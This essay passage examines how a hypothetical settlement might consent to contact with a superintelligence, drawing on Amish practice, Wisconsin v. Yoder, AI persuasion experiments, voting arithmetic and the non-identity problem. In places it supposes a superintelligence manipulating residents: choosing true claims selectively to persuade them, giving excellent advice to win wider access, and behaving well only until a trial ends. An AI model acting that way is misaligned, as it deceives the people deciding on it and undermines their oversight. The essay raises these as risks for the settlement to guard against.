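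A shared outdoor telephone meets most emergency needs. It interrupts dinner or replaces a visit less easily than one in the kitchen, and neighbours can see who uses it and how often. Most calls are outgoing, because a telephone ringing in an empty shed goes unanswered. In the settlement, a public terminal that only residents could activate would work similarly. The nurse could ask the superintelligence her questions, the carpenter would never hear from it, and using the terminal would remain a deliberate act. The Marubo's limits on internet hours have a similar purpose, but they restrict when people can use the internet rather than where.

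The compromise has drawbacks for both sides. Someone with a sick child has to run down the lane in the dark, and strict members may still think that the telephone brings in too much of the outside world. The compromise also depended on telephones being wired in place. Mobile phones have been much harder for Amish communities to control because they can be hidden in a pocket. The settlement could keep watch over one fixed terminal, but the arrangement would probably fail if the superintelligence offered everyone a device the size of a button.

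Amish people also accept their community's rules at baptism, in late adolescence or early adulthood. Someone who leaves before baptism usually avoids the shunning that can follow a broken vow. The settlement could similarly ask residents to accept its contact policy when they turn 18, and help those who reject it to leave.

### Children whose parents choose for them

By 18, though, a person has already had a childhood that somebody else chose. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far parents may go in making that choice. Three fathers, two from the Old Order Amish and one from a related church, kept their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after the eighth grade, although Wisconsin required attendance until 16. A county court fined each father $5.

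The fathers believed that high school would endanger their children's salvation. John Hostetler, an expert on Amish society, testified that compulsory attendance would harm the children psychologically and destroy the Old Order Amish community in the United States. The Court ruled for the fathers, stressing the Amish record of nearly three centuries, their success in training children for farm life, and the small difference between what the state required and what the Amish already accepted.

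A secular refuser could not rely on this judgment. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the Constitution's protection of religion would not have covered Henry David Thoreau, who withdrew to Walden Pond because he rejected the values of his time. The carpenter is more like Thoreau than like the Amish, and most people who would refuse contact probably are too. If the settlement protected only religious refusers, it would leave out people whose objections were just as serious, and someone would have to judge whose faith was real.

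Justice White agreed with the result but thought the case was close. Some Amish children might want to become ballet dancers or nuclear physicists, and he saw a legitimate public interest in preparing them for a life other than their parents'. He would have seen the case very differently if the parents had wanted no schooling at all.

Justice Douglas dissented in part, because the Court had treated the parents' wishes as the children's. Frieda Yoder was the only child who had testified, and she shared her father's objection to high school, so Douglas accepted the ruling for him. He would not extend it to the other two fathers, since nobody had asked their children. He wrote that a child mature enough to have conflicting wishes should have a say, and that "it is the future of the student" that was at stake. Justice Stewart replied that nothing in the record suggested that the children disagreed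 with their parents. That is true, but the record was unlikely to show disagreement when the other children had not been asked.

In the settlement, Douglas's argument applies both to a girl of 15 who wants to use a link that her parents refuse and to a boy of 15 who dreads the one his parents have installed in the kitchen. Asking teenagers what they want is necessary but may not be enough. One who has talked to a superintelligence every day since the age of five may want to continue because those conversations shaped her, and one who has never heard of it can't want contact with it.

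White's concern with keeping options open suggests a policy for younger children. The settlement could teach them what the superintelligence is, what people use it for and why others refuse it, but not let them talk to it directly. From about 15, they could decide for themselves whether to use the public terminal, whatever their parents wanted. This would leave more options open than early contact, because a 15-year-old can't undo ten years of conversations. Some children would lose a head start, and a sick child should not have to wait.

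### Testing four remedies

The settlement could offer dissenters several remedies, but each would exclude someone. The nurse's case for a remedy is strongest under the closed policy, which would let her leave and return after a delay. Santa Clara Pueblo's rules for some new members are a useful model. Adults who join under these rules are conditional members for up to two years, with access to health care and schooling but no vote or right to hold land. The Pueblo designed the rules for people joining and excludes anyone who has given up membership, but the settlement could adapt them for people coming home. The nurse could then live and work in the settlement again immediately, and vote on contact after a year or two.

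The delay would give her neighbours time to see whether she had changed and whether any treatment she had received had side effects. Some influence might also wear off, since the effects in the persuasion experiments faded considerably within months. But a lasting change of mind wouldn't wear off and might not show within any set period, so no delay can guarantee that she returns unchanged. A short delay would let half the settlement take turns crossing the border, which would defeat the closed policy, and a long one would come close to banishment. The remedy doesn't help patients who can't travel or parents who can't leave their children. It also doesn't help the carpenter under an open policy if he has nowhere without contact to go.

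A separate district would let both of them stay in the settlement. Suppose 200 adults move to a district with links and 800 remain in one without. The 800 keep neighbours who also abstain, which is what the carpenter wanted. But a settlement of this size has one clinic and one school, and if the nurse moves, the 800 lose her care. The smaller district may not be able to support its own clinic. The arrangement also doesn't work for couples who disagree, children whose parents live on different sides, or farmers whose land is in the other district. If the two districts trade, competition will still put pressure on the 800.

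The supervised terminal does better for patients with urgent needs, because nobody has to leave or move. It fails people who have something to hide from the supervisors. In a settlement of 1,000, a woman who wants to ask how to divorce her husband may find his cousin on duty. She is the kind of person Okin had in mind, and supervision could make her one source of advice dangerous. The settlement could let her choose her supervisor from a list, and seal the record unless a court found signs of a serious threat. The terminal also fails residents who think any channel is too much, and the nurse could still repeat what she has heard.

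Compensation can fill some of these gaps. Under a closed policy, the settlement could pay for patients to travel across the border for treatment. Under an open policy, it could pay residents whom the policy leaves worse off. Suppose 50 unwilling residents would each need $2,000 a year to feel no worse off. The other 950 adults would each have to pay about $105 a year, and if they thought contact wasn't worth that much, they would have good reason to reconsider it. As with the voting threshold, residents would have a motive to exaggerate their losses. Compensation also can't help a patient who dies waiting, and people like the Amish parents would be unlikely to accept money for their children's salvation.

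A terminal combined with a funded right to refuse it would probably leave the fewest people without help. The nurse would get her advice and the carpenter would keep a clinic he could use. He would still lose the company of neighbours who lived as he did. The settlement could prevent that only by denying treatment to the nurse's patients, and he would need a stronger reason than his own preference to ask that of the patients. A people whose language or faith survived nowhere else might have such a reason, though it would still have to arrange help for its sick.

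## Whether consent can be informed and withdrawn

A supervised terminal that people have a right to refuse may leave the fewest people without help, but somebody still has to agree to it. Valid consent requires information and a real chance to withdraw. Contact with a superintelligence makes both hard to provide, whether the nurse decides alone or all 1,000 adults vote.

A patient who doubts her surgeon can ask another surgeon or people who have had the operation. The residents are in a worse position because the superintelligence knows most about what contact would do to them, and it may also be the one asking for their consent. They can't question it without starting contact, but if they vote without questioning it, they can only guess at the effects.

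The residents could question people in a town that already has links. Those people know what happened there, but contact may have changed their opinion of it. Letters and records from before the town's first link would help the residents compare what the townspeople once wanted with what they now say they are glad to have.

### How far conversation with AI shifts opinions

Experiments with today's AI give some idea of how the residents' opinions could shift if they heard the superintelligence out before voting. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three of the largest, in which 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The researchers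 estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. In one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to rely on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible, but they were also less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, an AI system that checked claims by searching the web rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The system's ratings correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of claims. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims probably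 didn't cause the persuasion, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use facts. A superintelligence might therefore be able to persuade people with true claims alone, by choosing which ones to mention.

Chatbots change people's votes in elections less easily than their opinions on single issues. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that supported candidates in three countries. Among more than 2,300 Americans, the conversations raised support for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump by two or three points, and about a third of that remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. In Canada, people whose chatbot supported Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those whose chatbot supported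 his rival. A smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics moved opinions by roughly 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine, although Scientific American reports that only about 500 people took part. Most Americans had settled views on Trump, while probably fewer had thought much about psychedelics, and a first vote on contact with a superintelligence would be more like the ballot measure.

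*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with human persuaders in experiments involving 6,923 listeners. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person. Among listeners who replied to a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Listeners were also bad at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

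Tracking people's opinions may not show whether AI has influenced their consent. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults whether they wanted to sign real petitions, which meant entering their names and email addresses on a separate website. A conversation with AI made people more likely to sign, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A superintelligence could therefore get sympathetic residents to apply for links without changing the settlement's opinions.

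### A vote after the superintelligence has spoken

Suppose 620 of the 1,000 adults favour private links, and the rule requires more than 800 votes. Each resident then talks to the superintelligence once. If it persuades 48% of the 380 opponents and no supporter changes their mind, 802 people vote yes. The 48% rate may be too high for today's AI, since people probably hold firmer views about their own home than about most government policies, but it may be too low for a superintelligence.

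If opinions fade as they did in the experiments, a vote held the next morning would record them when they were furthest from residents' usual views, and the links would remain after enthusiasm for them had faded. The settlement could instead wait several months after the last conversation before voting. Patients would have to wait longer, and the delay would help less if residents kept repeating the superintelligence's arguments to one another.

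It would be easier for the residents to ask for the superintelligence's case in writing, limit its length and give an opponent the same space. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. AI also lost its advantage over coached debaters when researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages. A short written case would therefore put less pressure on the residents, but it would also leave out much that they might want to know.

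Telling people that an AI wrote a document may not protect them from being persuaded by it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that AI-written messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, with no significant difference between readers told that an AI was the author and those told that a person was. Suspicion of the speaker protects people better. In the experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot argued for views that academic economists share, and people who thought it was biased were harder to persuade. But those views were probably correct, so suspicion can also keep people from learning something true.

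### Whether an assembly is harder to sway

If one person's consent is enough, the superintelligence need only find the resident who is easiest to persuade. Requiring a majority vote in an assembly prevents this, but it can also make a good persuader more likely to succeed. Suppose an assembly has 51 members, and the superintelligence has a 40% chance of winning over each of them independently. Its chance of winning a majority is about 7%. If its chance with each member is 60%, its chance of a majority rises to about 93%. Requiring 75% support, as Kyi and colleagues suggest for consent assemblies, cuts that 93% to about 1%. But if its chance with each member is 90%, it will almost always win 75% support too.

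How an assembly hears the evidence also matters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, analysed 507 people's judgements of unfamiliar claims about science and technology. About half the participants started with a mistaken view of the general topic. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not meaningfully change (51% to 49%). When two copies of the same AI argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Accuracy rose most, from 46% to 65%, in small groups whose votes the researchers weighted by each member's confidence. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

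This supports hearing two opposed cases and collecting votes privately before any discussion. However, the experiment used questions with known answers, and "should we allow contact?" has none. Two copies of a superintelligence might argue about medicine without either mentioning dependence. The settlement also can't simply leave the judging to a weaker AI that it trusts. Debate made GPT-5.2 somewhat more accurate, but it reduced the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

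It would also be unwise to seat AI systems in the assembly. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents describe an abstract shape to one another over 40 rounds. Agreement was 8% stronger than in all-human groups when an eighth of the group was AI, and 23% weaker when a third was. When AI made up three-quarters of the group, agreement was strong again, but the ideas in the final descriptions came entirely from the AI agents. Human-led groups had settled on things like a sitting rabbit, while AI-led groups listed triangles and squares. Describing shapes is very different from voting on contact, but a nearly unanimous assembly could also have got its ideas from its AI members, and the vote count wouldn't show it.

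### Deferring to a better judge

If the superintelligence knows best and never misleads anyone, the residents might sensibly decide to vote however it advises. Each adult would still have one vote, but no vote would express a resident's own judgement. Christiano defends majority rule because it treats people as equals when they are all fallible and they disagree. If everyone defers to the superintelligence, the residents are equal only in the sense that none of them has any influence.

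Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, in which a computer briefly interviews one voter and decides who will run the country. They argue that a people's collective will doesn't exist independently of the procedures that express it. AI can summarise opinions and help people find common ground, but its summaries should guide people like a compass and never bind them. On this view, Asimov's computer could not have discovered how the people would choose, however much it knew, because they had not yet made a choice.

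*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* brings together several other objections to superintelligent rule. David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone may give orders because she knows more. Daniel Viehoff argues that one can fully accept that experts know better and still deny them political authority. Hélène Landemore defends democracy because, she argues, diverse groups who deliberate do better than individual experts. Her argument is the most vulnerable here because it depends on who gets better answers, and a superintelligence might outperform such groups. Estlund's and Viehoff's arguments would still hold if it did. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) goes further, arguing that even an AI with the right values would need proper authority to exercise power, and that it is very unlikely ever to have it.

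Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether the public or the people who know best should decide which values AI follows. They think the best objection to rule by the knowledgeable is that it coerces people illegitimately. Defenders of democratic control who make this objection must show that an AI's design can coerce its users, that this would be illegitimate, that a democratic procedure would justify the coercion, and that rule by the knowledgeable could not avoid it. The nurse who takes advice about a fever is hardly coerced. Her neighbours have a better complaint if the superintelligence in effect writes a law that the settlement then enforces against them.

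One reply is that people rely on experts every day, as when they cross a bridge without repeating the engineer's calculations. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) discusses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of an authority as someone you correctly believe knows more than you do in a particular field, at a particular time and for a particular purpose. This kind of authority is compatible with equality, because a nurse can be an authority for a farmer on wounds while he is one for her on soil.

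That reply is right about experts whom people can check. Other engineers inspect the bridge, and the town can dismiss the one who built it. The residents can check a fever treatment by counting how many patients recover, but they can't check a prediction that contact will be good for their grandchildren, because the result will come too late to help them decide. They can reasonably defer on fevers and decide for themselves whether to open the settlement. Years of excellent fever advice would be weak evidence on the larger question, since a superintelligence that wanted wider access would have good reason to provide it. The residents can dismiss the superintelligence only if they can still do without it.

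### What remains after a link closes

A resident can withdraw consent by unplugging her link to a superintelligence, but she can't forget what she learnt through it or take back what she told her neighbours. Dependence can last even longer. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* imagines a hospital where AI reads the scans. Junior doctors learn from images that the AI has already marked, while senior doctors lose practice and catch fewer of its errors. Switching the AI off would not restore the hospital's earlier level of skill. The paper argues that habits, infrastructure and the number of other users can make a bad arrangement difficult or impossible to leave.

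Dependence also changes what a vote should require. Suppose the residents set the threshold at 80% because they judged unwanted contact four times as bad as missing out. This follows from the formula c/(b + c), where c is the harm of unwanted contact and b is the harm of missing out. If after five years losing the links would hurt their users four times as much as it would have at the start, the two harms are equal, and the links can continue with just over 50% support. If losing the links would hurt 16 times as much, 20% is enough. The arithmetic is correct each time, because people really would suffer more. But a mistake becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts, even if the settlement votes every year and follows its own rule.

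The hardest case is a patient who depends on a medicine that only the superintelligence can supply. If 40 residents would die without it, the settlement's right to close the link is worth very little. The settlement could store a year's supply, or insist on learning how to make the medicine before anyone starts taking it. The clinic could also work without the link for one week in every ten and record what went wrong. These measures are expensive, and waiting to learn how to make the medicine would keep some patients from a drug that could save them now.

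### How a trial can settle the matter

A settlement can't fully undo contact, so it has good reason to begin with a little. Suppose there is a 70% chance that contact is good for the settlement, with a gain of 50 units, and a 30% chance that it is bad, with a loss of 100. Opening permanently has an expected value of 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5. Now suppose a small trial would reveal whether contact is good, and the settlement would lose only 5 units if it is bad. The settlement would continue only after a good result, so the expected value is 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 5 = 33.5.

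Nearly all of that gain disappears, and the expected value returns to 5, if the trial does the full 100 units of damage before anyone can stop it. The same happens if the superintelligence behaves perfectly until the trial ends, because the residents then learn nothing useful and go ahead. The calculation also leaves out patients who die during the trial.

A trial can also change the people who will judge it. Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre for seven months in 2006 before holding a referendum. Most residents had opposed the charge, but traffic fell by about a fifth, opinion shifted, and the city's voters narrowly approved it. The usual explanation is that people learnt the charge worked, and a supporter of contact could hope that a trial would teach people the same about contact. But most of the traffic came back when the trial ended, so voters could compare the city with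 and without the charge. After a year of links, the residents could not get the old settlement back for comparison. If they voted to continue, it would be hard to tell whether they had learnt that contact was good or whether contact had just changed them into people who liked it.

The settlement can reduce this problem by writing down before the trial what would count as failure, such as a closed school or a clinic that can't manage without the link. Permissions should still expire, and the settlement should switch off the links for several months before each renewal vote so that some of the persuasion can wear off. Patients in the middle of treatment would need an exception.

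Consent that expires on a fixed date may expire too late if change is fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that advanced AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, and that learning by trial and error would then be too slow. At that rate, a one-year permission would cover ten years' worth of new technology. Permission could instead lapse whenever the superintelligence offered something of a new kind, so that consent to medical advice would not extend to new kinds of medicine.

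### People who are not yet born

Unlike a 15-year-old, people born 50 years from now can't tell the settlement what they want, though they may live with the decision for longer than anyone who votes on it.

Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to bind the next. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, he calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that long. Madison replied that some debts pay for things that benefit later generations, and that a government which kept expiring would lose people's respect. An advantage of applying Jefferson's rule to contact is that a decision to stay closed would expire just as a decision to open would. But the rule protects later generations only if they can still choose, and after 19 years of full opening,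 people might depend on contact as much as they now depend on electricity, which would make it very hard to vote to close.

There may be a duty to keep both choices open, which seems to favour staying closed, because a closed settlement can still open later but can't undo contact once it has happened. The Inter-American Court's precaution against irreversible harm supports the same conclusion.

The objection is that refusing contact also decides for people who can't be asked. A girl born with a disease that the superintelligence could have cured will die of it without having had a choice. The offer of contact may lapse, or come back on worse terms. If the founders require 80% support to allow contact, 79% of their grandchildren could want it and be unable to have it.

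Closing the settlement to the superintelligence and opening it fully both take choices away, but from different people. Closure takes them permanently from the sick in each generation, though the next generation can still choose to open. Full opening helps the sick but may leave no later generation able to live without the superintelligence. A supervised terminal for medical questions takes fewer choices from both groups, as long as the settlement keeps training people who can work unaided.

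The decision affects who the future residents will be, which makes it hard to ask what they would consent to. Contact would change who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations hardly anyone born in the open settlement would have existed in the closed one. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A woman born in the open settlement can't say that closure would have been better for her, because she would never have been born if the settlement had closed. Parfit still thought it wrong to choose a policy that leaves future people much worse off than others who could have lived instead. The voters can't ask either group for permission, but they can ask how many votes, years and deaths it would take for people in 50 years to reverse the decision.
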